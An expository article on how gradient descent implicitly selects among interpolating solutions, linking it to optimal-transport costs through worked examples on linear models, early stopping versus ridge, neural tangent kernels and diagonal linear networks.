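# Implicit regularisation by gradient descent and its reading as an optimal-transport cost

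## Why the training method decides which solution is found, and what optimal transport measures

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to end at particular solutions when many others would fit the data equally well and the objective does not distinguish between them. The term comes from machine learning, especially the study of neural networks, which often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples. Optimal transport, which Gaspard Monge began in the eighteenth century, is the study of how to move one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost. The two subjects are connected because training moves the parameters from a starting point until they fit the data well, and in some cases mathematicians can write down a cost that the training path minimises.

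### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a network to sort photographs, we collect labelled photographs and change the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures the mismatch, where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. For numerical targets, a common choice is the sum of squared errors, which is zero exactly when the network fits every example.

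Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the other way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k),$$

with $\eta$ the step size. In practice people usually compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent (SGD). If $\eta$ shrinks while the number of steps grows in proportion, the jagged path settles onto a smooth curve that satisfies

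$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

This is gradient flow, and its time $t$ is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. *On the Stability and Convergence of Flow Map Training* (2026) defines time the same way and gives the usual reason for studying the flow, which is that it avoids the complications of finite steps and is still a relevant model of practical training. Along the flow the loss falls at the rate $|\nabla L|^2$, so the path stops only where the gradient is zero. If the loss is smooth, the starting point determines the whole path.

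### A line of perfect fits

An over-parameterised model has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly in many different ways. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single example with input $(1,2)$ and target 5. The loss $\tfrac12(w_1+2w_2-5)^2$ is zero everywhere on the line $w_1+2w_2=5$. Each point on that line is an interpolating solution, meaning a setting of the weights that fits every training example exactly. Three such solutions are $(1,2)$, $(5,0)$ and $(0,2.5)$. For the new input $(1,0)$ they predict 1, 5 and 0, and the training example does not determine which prediction is right.

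The training method determines which solution is found, and the new input plays no part in this. The gradient of this loss is always a multiple of $(1,2)$, so gradient flow can only move along that direction, and the point where it meets the line of solutions depends on where it started. A method that moves the weights differently can reach the line at a different point.

| Procedure | Start | End | Prediction for (1, 0) |
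|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient flow | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Change only the weight with the larger gradient | (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

All three runs finish with zero loss. With $n$ examples and $d$ weights, a linear model has to solve $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns. If $d$ exceeds $n$ and no equation follows from the others, the solutions form a flat set of dimension $d-n$. For a neural network the set is generally curved and much harder to describe, but there are still many solutions that fit the data. In the lecture slides *Implicit Biases*, Montúfar (2024) lists what can change which one training reaches: the loss, the optimisation algorithm, the way the model is parametrised, and settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the initialisation (the parameter values at the start of training).

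### Explicit and implicit regularisation

The older way to choose among solutions with equal loss is to state a preference in advance. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises, for instance, $L(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the weight vector. Practitioners call this penalty weight decay. In the two-weight example, a vanishingly small $\lambda$ selects $(1,2)$, the point on the line closest to the origin. Gradient flow from $(0,0)$ reaches the same point without a penalty, so its preference for that point is called implicit.

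In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat the final weights as if they minimised $L+R$, where $R$ is a hypothetical penalty that need not have been programmed. At such a minimum the two gradients must cancel, $\nabla R=-\nabla L$, so the loss gradient that remains when training stops can be used to estimate $R$. This method recovered $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties (the sum of the weights' absolute values, and of their squares) that they had added themselves, as well as the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for gradient descent stopped early.

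When training reaches an interpolating solution, the loss gradient there is zero. The natural statement is then that training arrives at the solution with the smallest $R(\theta)$ among all $\theta$ with $L(\theta)=0$. This claim is informative only if $R$ is fixed before the labels are known, because otherwise one could always construct a function that is lowest wherever training stopped.

The existence of a useful $R$ has to be proved case by case, and the proofs mostly cover simple models. Rudoler and colleagues note that much of the existing work concerns shallow or linear networks trained by gradient flow or full-batch gradient descent, which are quite different from what practitioners use. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, covers gradient flow on networks whose layers are multiplied together entry by entry. In this simple case, training ends at the solution closest to the starting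 point under a suitable measure of closeness. The survey cautions that finding this measure was not trivial, and that for other networks and losses it may be hard to tell whether one exists.

### Networks that fit random labels

Experiments made the question pressing. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with no explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. The test error kept falling as they added more units, although classical statistics predicts that it should rise. They then randomised five per cent of the labels to provoke overfitting, and still saw no significant overfitting as the network grew.

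They argued from this that the great majority of perfect fits available to a large network would do badly on new data, so the optimiser could not be finding a typical one. They suggested that it was moving towards solutions of low "complexity", perhaps of small norm, but admitted that they did not know the right measure. Random batches were probably not the cause, since a conjugate gradient method using all the data at once gave almost identical results.

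In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Without explicit regularisation, it correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. They then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained again with the same optimiser and settings. The network again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

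They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can assign any chosen values to $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For 50,000 images, each cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in their network.

Explicit regularisers explain only part of the test accuracy. Weight decay and random cropping of the images together raised test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect of regularisation was larger on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where accuracy was 77.84% with all the regularisers and 59.80% without them. Even that is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

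We therefore cannot explain why a network does well on real data only by what it *can* represent, since the same network can also represent nonsense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws this conclusion from the experiment and lists what a better explanation might use instead, including margins, norms, the geometry of the data and the bias of the algorithm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the result as a puzzle ten years later.

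However, the experiment is weaker evidence for implicit regularisation than people sometimes think. The optimiser was also the same in both runs, and only the labels differed. A preference for certain functions helps on new data when the true pattern resembles those functions, and the random labels had no pattern to resemble. Zhang and colleagues themselves doubted that regularisers were the fundamental reason for good performance, because the networks still did well with all of them removed. By implicit regularisers they meant, at that point, early stopping and batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's outputs). Researchers can switch both of those off, but they can only replace the descent method with another.

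### Couplings and the Wasserstein-2 distance

If training tends to find solutions that are in some sense near its starting point, we need a way to measure how near they are. Ordinary distance works for two lists of weights. Optimal transport measures how near two distributions are, such as the weights of thousands of interchangeable neurons before and after training.

Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be distributions with total mass 1. A coupling $\pi$ of the two is a plan for moving the first onto the second. It specifies how much mass goes from each place $x$ to each place $y$, subject to the condition that the departures add up to $\mu$ and the arrivals add up to $\nu$. A plan may split a particle, sending half of it left and half right, which a rule assigning one destination to each starting point could not do. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest mean squared displacement that any plan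 achieves:

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\pi}\int |x-y|^2\,d\pi(x,y).$$

Two particles of mass one half start at positions 0 and 1, and the target has the same masses at 2 and 3. The straight matching sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. Both particles move a distance 2, so the mean squared distance is 4. The crossed matching sends 0 to 3 and 1 to 2, with squared distances 9 and 1 and a mean of 5. If a fraction $p$ of each particle goes the crossed way, the mean squared distance is $4+p$, so splitting does not help either. Hence $W_2^2=4$ and $W_2=2$. Both matchings have a mean *unsquared* distance of 2, and the straight one is better only because one move of distance 3 adds more to the sum of squares than two moves of distance 2.

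### Transport as a flow

A coupling fixes where the mass ends up and is silent about the route. To describe the route, let $\rho_t$ be the distribution at time $t$ and $v_t(x)$ the velocity of the mass that is at $x$ at that moment. The two have to satisfy the continuity equation,

$$\frac{\partial \rho_t}{\partial t}+\nabla\cdot(\rho_t v_t)=0,$$

which is bookkeeping: the mass inside any region changes only by what flows across the region's boundary. As Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, explains, this can be read from either side. One can follow particles, each obeying $dx/dt=v_t(x)$, or one can watch the density at fixed places. The density alone does not pin down the velocities. A round Gaussian cloud that spins about its centre looks the same at every instant as one that stands still, though in the first case every particle away from the centre is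 moving.

In 2000 Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier proved that squared $W_2$ equals the least kinetic energy of any flow that carries $\mu$ to $\nu$ in unit time:

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\min_{(\rho,v)}\int_0^1\!\!\int |v_t(x)|^2\,d\rho_t(x)\,dt,$$

where the pair $(\rho,v)$ must satisfy the continuity equation, start at $\mu$ and end at $\nu$. The minimum also gets rid of useless motion like the spinning, which costs energy and transports nothing.

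A particle that travels from $x(0)$ to $x(1)$ in unit time has a squared displacement no larger than the time average of its squared speed, and the two are equal only if it moves in a straight line at constant speed. Averaging over all particles shows that the energy of a flow is at least the cost of the coupling it produces, which is at least $W_2^2$. The energy equals $W_2^2$ when each particle moves straight to its destination under the optimal coupling at constant speed.

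In the example, both particles move at speed 2 for one unit of time, and the kinetic energy is $\tfrac12\cdot 4+\tfrac12\cdot 4=4$, as the formula requires. If they instead move at speed 1 for the first half of the time and speed 3 for the second, they still arrive on time, but the energy is 5. The crossed matching also has energy 5 when each particle keeps a constant speed, 3 for one and 1 for the other. In that case the particles meet at position 1.5 at half-time, and since they are identical, we can swap their labels there without changing the flow. After the swap, the paths no longer cross, but each particle changes speed halfway. Giving each particle a constant speed of 2 instead lowers the energy from 5 to 4.

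Papers differ in how they scale the energy and in the length of time they allow. *On the extremal points of the ball of the Benamou–Brenier energy* (Bredies, Carioni and colleagues, 2021) puts a factor of $\tfrac12$ in front of the energy, which makes the minimum $\tfrac12W_2^2$, or 2 in the example. The formulas above omit this factor. Over a span $T$ the least energy is $W_2^2/T$, a relation that *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) states as equality up to the factor $T$. With two units of time the particles need only speed 1, and the energy drops to 2. The least energy approaches zero as $T$ grows, so a kinetic cost can explain a preference among destinations only if the time is fixed or a second term penalises longer times.

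Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Train Your Neural ODE* that the kinetic energy of an arbitrary flow is only an upper bound on the transport cost. Training paths bend, and they slow down as the loss flattens. The energy along such a path is an action, meaning that it depends on the whole path, and it generally exceeds the minimum needed to connect the two end points.

### What moves, and what counts as time

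$W_2$ can measure the cost of moving things other than sand or probability. Peyré's survey applies the same equations to samples from an image generator, the weights of a network and the tokens (fragments of text) inside a language model. A claim that a network "minimises transport cost" therefore means little unless its author specifies which objects move and what represents time.

In one reading, training transports the weights, and time is training time. If the whole network is a single point in a space with one axis per weight, its distribution is one particle, $W_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and optimal transport adds nothing. Alternatively, each neuron in a layer can be a particle, which makes the layer a cloud of particles. This is a natural description of a network with one hidden layer, because swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's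 output unchanged.

The measured distance a layer travels in training can depend on whether we track each neuron or treat the weights as a cloud. Suppose a run takes one neuron's weight from 0 to 3 and another's from 1 to 2. Neuron by neuron, the mean squared displacement is 5. As a cloud, the layer has moved from $\{0,1\}$ to $\{2,3\}$, and $W_2^2$ is 4 because optimal transport pairs 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. Work on very wide networks uses the cloud description, in which gradient descent becomes a gradient flow with $W_2$ as its distance. *Implicit Regularization of Large Neural Networks via Mean-Field Formulation* (Acciaio, Heiss and colleagues, 2026) starts from the random-label puzzle and, in this setting, describes early-stopped training as a trade-off between lowering the loss and limiting kinetic energy.

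In the other common reading, the data move and depth plays the role of time. Each layer of a deep network slightly shifts the representation of an input, such as an image or a sentence. Finlay and colleagues work in the limit of continuous depth and add the kinetic energy of the data to the loss to make the paths straight and easy to compute. *Nonlocal Mean-Field Control and Layer-Decoupled Training for Transformers* (2026) similarly adds a Benamou–Brenier energy to the training objective for the tokens in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In both cases the transport cost is an explicit penalty, and showing that gradient descent would keep it small without that penalty requires a separate argument.

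The data can move only a short distance through the layers even when the parameters have moved far during training, and vice versa. For example, a layer that adds $abx$ to its input $x$ does not move the data when $a=0$, however far training has moved $b$.

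## Linear models, where gradient descent finds the fit nearest its starting point

In the two-weight example, gradient flow from $(3,0)$ ended at $(3.4,0.8)$, the point on the line of perfect fits closest to $(3,0)$. Every linear model behaves this way under squared error, and the proof is short.

### Why the limit is the nearest fit

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the training inputs, the rows of a matrix $X$, let $y$ be the list of targets, and let training start at $w_0$. The loss and its gradient are

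$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\|Xw-y\|^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i\cdot w-y_i)\,x_i .$$

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it, so $w(t)-w_0$ stays in the span of the inputs. If an interpolating solution exists, the flow converges to one, denoted $w_\infty$.

Let $w'$ be any other interpolating solution. Since both fit the data, $X(w'-w_\infty)=0$, so the difference between them is perpendicular to every training input, and hence to $w_\infty-w_0$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

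$$\|w'-w_0\|^2=\|w_\infty-w_0\|^2+\|w'-w_\infty\|^2 ,$$

and $w_\infty$ is closer to the start than $w'$. In the example, the squared distance from $(3,0)$ to $(3.4,0.8)$ is 0.8. The solution $(5,0)$ is at squared distance 4, which is 0.8 plus the 3.2 that separates the two solutions.

Gradient descent with small enough steps ends at the same point. So does SGD when it converges to a perfect fit, because, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, each of its updates is a multiple of a training input. The argument requires a loss whose gradient vanishes only when prediction and target agree, which holds for squared error but not for the logistic loss common in classification.

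From $w_0=0$, gradient descent converges to the interpolating solution of smallest norm, which is the form of the result people often quote. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) notes that varying the start yields every interpolating solution. With a small explicit ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$, gradient descent instead ends within a distance of order $\lambda$ of the minimum-norm solution wherever it starts, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

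In the language of transport, training ends at the perfect fit that is cheapest to reach, although the path there usually bends.

### Stopping early

The path bends because gradient flow fits some directions sooner than others. Let $v$ be an eigenvector of $X^\top X/n$ with eigenvalue $s$, which is the mean squared size of the inputs along $v$. Start from zero, and let $c^*$ be the coordinate of the minimum-norm solution along $v$. The flow's coordinate $c$ satisfies $dc/dt=s(c^*-c)$, so

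$$c(t)=(1-e^{-st})\,c^* .$$

Ridge regression, which minimises $\frac1n\|Xw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$, gives $\frac{s}{s+\lambda}c^*$ instead. With $\lambda=1/t$ the fraction is $st/(1+st)$.

| $st$ | Recovered by gradient flow | Recovered by ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

Early-stopped gradient flow and ridge regression both shrink the fit most in the weak directions, where the inputs vary little and noise in the targets distorts the fit most. Gradient flow shrinks the strong directions much less than ridge does, so no single $\lambda$ makes the two agree in every direction. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that early stopping can still be written as an exact penalty. At time $t$, the flow minimises the same squared error plus a quadratic penalty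 whose strength in a direction with eigenvalue $s$ is $s/(e^{st}-1)$. This is close to $1/t$, the ridge value, in weak directions and almost zero in strong ones. The penalty depends on the inputs and the stopping time but not on the labels, as a genuine preference must.

Ali and colleagues then compared how well the two methods recover a true weight vector $\beta_0$. They assumed that the targets have mean $X\beta_0$ and uncorrelated noise of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and put no conditions on the inputs. If $b$ is the coordinate of $\beta_0$ in a direction with eigenvalue $s>0$, that direction contributes

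$$b^2e^{-2st}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\frac{(1-e^{-st})^2}{s}$$

to the expected squared error of gradient flow. The first term is the part of the signal not yet recovered, and the second is the noise already absorbed. For ridge, the fraction $st/(1+st)$ replaces $1-e^{-st}$ in both terms. Gradient flow always leaves less signal behind, and it absorbs at most $1.2985^2\approx1.686$ times as much noise. Its risk is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge with $\lambda=1/t$, at every stopping time and for every $\beta_0$. The same bound holds for predictions at the training inputs.

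For predictions at new inputs, the proof gives the bound only on average, for a $\beta_0$ equally likely to point in any direction. Under that assumption, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22 when both methods are optimally tuned. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, it was 1.0036.

Assuming that all directions are equally likely favours ridge, because ridge is the optimal method in that case. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and instead requires that the linear model be correct, that the rescaled input coordinates be independent and not heavy-tailed, and that the signal not be too large relative to the noise. Under these conditions, for any ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's excess risk on new data is at most a constant multiple of ridge's, though the constant can exceed 1.69.

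The reverse does not hold, because ridge shrinks the strong directions too much when the target lies mostly in them. For example, with eigenvalues that fall as the inverse square of their rank and a sufficiently smooth target, the excess risk of ridge can fall no faster than $n^{-4/5}$ on some problems, while gradient descent achieves $n^{-8/9}$. Gradient descent can in turn do worse than SGD. On another problem that Wu and colleagues constructed, one pass of SGD had excess risk of order $(\log n)/n$, while gradient descent had excess risk of at least order $n^{-0.2}$ at every stopping time.

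### Wide networks that behave like linear models

Nothing so far requires the model to be linear in its *input*. We can replace $x$ with any fixed list of features computed from it, and the nearest-fit result holds for the weights on those features. A neural network $f(x;\theta)$ is not linear in its weights, but close to its initialisation $\theta_0$ it is approximately so:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

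The features are now the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. Their inner product, $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$.

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that for a fully connected network with suitably scaled random weights, the kernel tends to a fixed, non-random limit as the layers become infinitely wide, and that it stays there during training. Under the loss $\frac12\|f-y\|^2$, the vector $f_t$ of outputs on the training inputs then follows

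$$f_t=y+e^{-tK}(f_0-y),$$

where $K$ now denotes the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Each eigendirection of this matrix closes its gap to the labels at its own exponential rate, exactly as in least squares.

The weights of a wide network barely move during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits for $2^{17}$ steps. As the width $n$ grew, the relative change in the weights shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the input and output weights and as $1/n$ for the weights between hidden layers. The outputs still change by a finite amount, because very many weights each contribute a little.

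The nearest-fit result now says that a network in this kernel regime reaches the perfect fit with the smallest squared weight displacement $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. This is also a statement about functions. The displacement lies in the span of the features of the training inputs, so $\theta-\theta_0=\sum_i a_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)$ for some numbers $a_i$. The output therefore changes by $g(x)=\sum_i a_iK(x,x_i)$, and

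$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jK(x_i,x_j).$$

The right-hand side is the squared norm of $g$ in the function space defined by the kernel, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Moving the training outputs by a distance $c$ along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives a squared norm of $c^2/\lambda$, so the same change has a squared norm a hundred times larger in a direction whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller.

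Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, call the penalty $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ anchored ridge. Ordinary weight decay, which measures distance from zero, agrees with it in general only when the weights start at zero. They also note that the end point of training does not determine the penalty, since infinitely many quadratic penalties select the same solution as their strength goes to zero. In the two-weight example from $(0,0)$, a penalty that weights movement along $(1,2)$ twice as heavily as perpendicular movement still picks $(1,2)$. They needed two further axioms to single out anchored ridge, both about the energy required to move the network's outputs from their initial values to the targets. Once the features change during training, anchored ridge pulls the weights away from the solution that gradient flow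 finds, even as its strength goes to zero.

### When the approximation holds, and what it costs

Width alone does not put a network in the kernel regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that scale does. Take a model whose initial output is zero and multiply its output by a large number $\alpha$. The weights now need to move only a distance of order $1/\alpha$ to fit the same targets, and over so short a distance the features hardly change. For squared error, a sufficient condition is

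$$\|h(\theta_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $h$ maps the weights to the network's outputs, $y^*$ is the target, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives of $h$. The condition holds when a small movement of the weights closes the gap to the target before curvature matters.

The effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. Suppose a layer of $m$ neurons has to change its output by about 1, with all the neurons contributing. If the network divides the sum by $\sqrt m$, each neuron needs to move by only about $1/\sqrt m$, and the network enters the kernel regime as $m$ grows. If it divides by $m$, each neuron has to move by about 1 however many there are, so the features change. The large-$m$ limit is then the mean-field limit, which describes the layer as a distribution of neurons that moves during training.

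In the kernel regime, a network's features are fixed before training, and they determine which functions it can fit with small changes to its weights. Chizat and colleagues tested how this affects generalisation by training two-layer networks to imitate a network with three hidden neurons on inputs with 100 coordinates. For wide networks, test error was high with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling but stayed near zero with the $1/m$ scaling, because neurons that move can turn towards the three directions that determine the target's output.

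On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 (a standard convolutional image network) reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when forced into the kernel regime. A widened ResNet-18 fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. These gaps overstate how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed, because the linearised networks were also hard to optimise and fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images. Two other methods with fixed features scored 82.3% and 84.2%. These scores are still at least five points below the ordinary networks, and at least this part of the gap probably comes from learning features.

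### Training time as a statistical estimate

Where the kernel does stay fixed, training time has a statistical meaning. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*, considered a random-effects model, in which the signal is itself a random draw with a stated covariance. Let $r=y-f_0$ be the gap between the labels and the initial outputs, and suppose that $r=u+\varepsilon$, where the signal $u$ has covariance $\sigma^2(e^{tK}-I)$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ has covariance $\sigma^2I$. The best linear prediction of $u$ multiplies $r$ by the covariance of the signal and by the inverse of the total covariance:

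$$(e^{tK}-I)\,e^{-tK}\,r=(I-e^{-tK})\,r .$$

This is exactly the gradient flow fit at time $t$. In a direction with $t\lambda=1$, the signal variance is $e-1\approx1.718$ times the noise variance, so the prediction keeps $1.718/2.718=0.632$ of the gap, the same fraction as in the table above. Ali and colleagues had already noticed that early-stopped least squares is a Bayes estimator for a particular Gaussian prior.

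The covariance was chosen to reproduce the training path, so the match is an algebraic identity and not evidence that real labels arise this way. What it offers is a model with $t$ as a parameter, which one can estimate from the training data. Yao and colleagues used restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method for estimating variances. If $c_k$ is the part of $r$ along the eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, the estimate minimises

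$$n\log\Big(\sum_k c_k^2e^{-t\lambda_k}\Big)+t\sum_k\lambda_k .$$

The first term falls as training fits the labels, and the second rises with time. The function is convex, and at its minimum the loss remaining in each direction, $c_k^2e^{-t\lambda_k}$, is uncorrelated with the eigenvalue. Before then, the remaining loss tends to be larger in directions with larger eigenvalues. The same model also gives a significance test of whether training is worthwhile, with $t=0$ as the null hypothesis.

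They proved that, as the sample grows, the prediction error at the estimated time approaches that of the best possible stopping time if the signal is concentrated in the strong directions and some regularity conditions hold. In three simulations with 1,000 examples, the best time was 3.7 to 8.9 times later than the estimate, but the test error had nearly levelled off by the estimated time. They also predicted four clinical traits, such as cholesterol and body mass index, from protein measurements in the UK Biobank. Their test errors were lower than those from stopping with a held-out validation set, but only by a negligible 0.0009 to 0.0015 of the trait's variance. The practical gain was in computing time, which fell from 8,400–10,100 seconds to 1,700–2,600. The method relies on squared error, continuous time and a fixed kernel.

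An estimated stopping time is useful only if stopping early helps, and sometimes it does not. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled images and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. In small or shallow networks, test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. Large, deep convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after they had memorised all the cars.

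They reproduced both behaviours in a solvable model with a fixed kernel and many input dimensions, where the kernel matrix is effectively a linear part plus a multiple of the identity. The identity part lets the model fit each random label at its own training point and has almost no effect on predictions elsewhere. According to their formulas, it also acts as a ridge penalty on the linear part, even at the end of training. If this penalty is too weak, stopping early helps. If it is too strong, test error falls throughout training but stays above what another kernel would achieve. At the best strength, between these two cases, the interpolating solution has a lower test error than any earlier stop or any other kernel in the family. How a trained network might acquire such a kernel is still unknown.

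## How multiplying parameters together changes the norm that is favoured

The nearest-fit result requires a model that is linear in its weights. The smallest model for which it fails is $f(x)=\theta_1\theta_2x$, fitted to one example with input 1 and target 1. The model is still linear in $x$, but the weights that fit the example exactly form the hyperbola $\theta_1\theta_2=1$.

### One product, one example

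With the loss $\frac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, gradient flow obeys

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt}=(1-\theta_1\theta_2)\,\theta_2,\qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt}=(1-\theta_1\theta_2)\,\theta_1 .$$

Multiplying the equation for $\theta_1$ by $\theta_1$ and the equation for $\theta_2$ by $\theta_2$ makes their right-hand sides equal. So $\theta_1^2$ and $\theta_2^2$ change at the same rate, and $\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2$ keeps its initial value throughout training.

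This determines the end point. From $(1.5,0)$ the difference of squares is 2.25. On the hyperbola $\theta_2=1/\theta_1$, so $\theta_1^2-1/\theta_1^2=2.25$. This gives $\theta_1^2\approx2.630$, and the flow ends at about $(1.622,0.617)$, which is 0.629 from the start. The closest point of the hyperbola is about $(1.703,0.587)$, at a distance of 0.621, so the nearest-fit result no longer holds exactly, though the difference is small. A flow that starts at $(0,0)$ never moves, because both derivatives are zero there. The origin is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

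The product $\beta=\theta_1\theta_2$ is all that matters for predictions, and it moves at the rate

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=-(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)\,L'(\beta),$$

where $L(\beta)=\frac12(\beta-1)^2$. The sum of squares can be found from the conserved difference, because $(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)^2=(\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2)^2+4\beta^2$. If $c$ is the size of the difference at the start, then

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=-\sqrt{c^2+4\beta^2}\;L'(\beta).$$

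The equation now depends on the two weights only through their product and the constant $c$. The product follows its own gradient flow, but at a speed that depends on its current size.

### Diagonal linear networks and mirror flow

A two-layer diagonal linear network applies this product to every input coordinate. It predicts $\sum_i u_iv_ix_i$, so it is a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. Because it can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, any difference in the solution comes from how training moves the weights.

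Each pair $(u_i,v_i)$ has its own conserved difference, of size $c_i$, and the rate equation holds for each coordinate with $\partial L/\partial\beta_i$ in place of $L'$. Dividing by the square root gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{2\beta_i}{c_i}\right)\right]=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i},$$

where arcsinh is the inverse of $\sinh z=(e^z-e^{-z})/2$. The bracket is the derivative of a convex function,

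$$\phi(\beta)=\sum_i\int_0^{\beta_i}\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{2z}{c_i}\right)dz ,$$

so the whole flow is $\frac{d}{dt}\nabla\phi(\beta)=-\nabla L(\beta)$. This is a mirror flow with potential $\phi$. Ordinary gradient flow is the case $\phi(\beta)=\frac12\|\beta\|^2$.

The potential determines the end point, by an argument that replaces Pythagoras' theorem with convexity. Suppose that training starts at $\beta=0$, where $\nabla\phi=0$, and converges to an interpolating solution $\beta_\infty$. As in ordinary linear regression, $\nabla L$ is always a combination of the training inputs, and so is $\nabla\phi(\beta_\infty)$. It is therefore perpendicular to $\beta'-\beta_\infty$ for any other interpolating solution $\beta'$, and convexity gives

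$$\phi(\beta')\ \ge\ \phi(\beta_\infty)+\nabla\phi(\beta_\infty)\cdot(\beta'-\beta_\infty)\ =\ \phi(\beta_\infty).$$

Training therefore ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest potential $\phi(\beta)$. If it starts from another point $\beta_0$, it ends at the interpolating solution that minimises $\phi(\beta)-\phi(\beta_0)-\nabla\phi(\beta_0)\cdot(\beta-\beta_0)$. This quantity is called the Bregman divergence, and it equals half the squared distance between $\beta$ and $\beta_0$ when $\phi=\frac12\|\beta\|^2$.

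### From the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ1 norm

To start at $\beta=0$ without starting at the saddle, set every $u_i$ to $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ and every $v_i$ to 0, so that $c_i=2\alpha^2$. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, use this start, and the potential then becomes

$$\phi_\alpha(\beta)=\sum_i\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,h\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad h(z)=1+z\operatorname{arcsinh}z-\sqrt{1+z^2}.$$

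In the kernel regime, where $\alpha$ is large, each term is close to $\beta_i^2/(4\alpha^2)$, and training selects the interpolating solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. This is because $\sqrt{c^2+4\beta^2}$ in the rate equation is close to $c$, so every coefficient moves at the same constant multiple of the ordinary gradient flow speed.

When $\alpha$ is small, the potential is close to $\ln(1/\alpha)\,\|\beta\|_1$, and training selects the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which usually has many coefficients equal to zero. Each coefficient now changes at a speed of roughly $2|\beta_i|$ times the gradient, so coefficients that have already grown keep growing faster than the rest.

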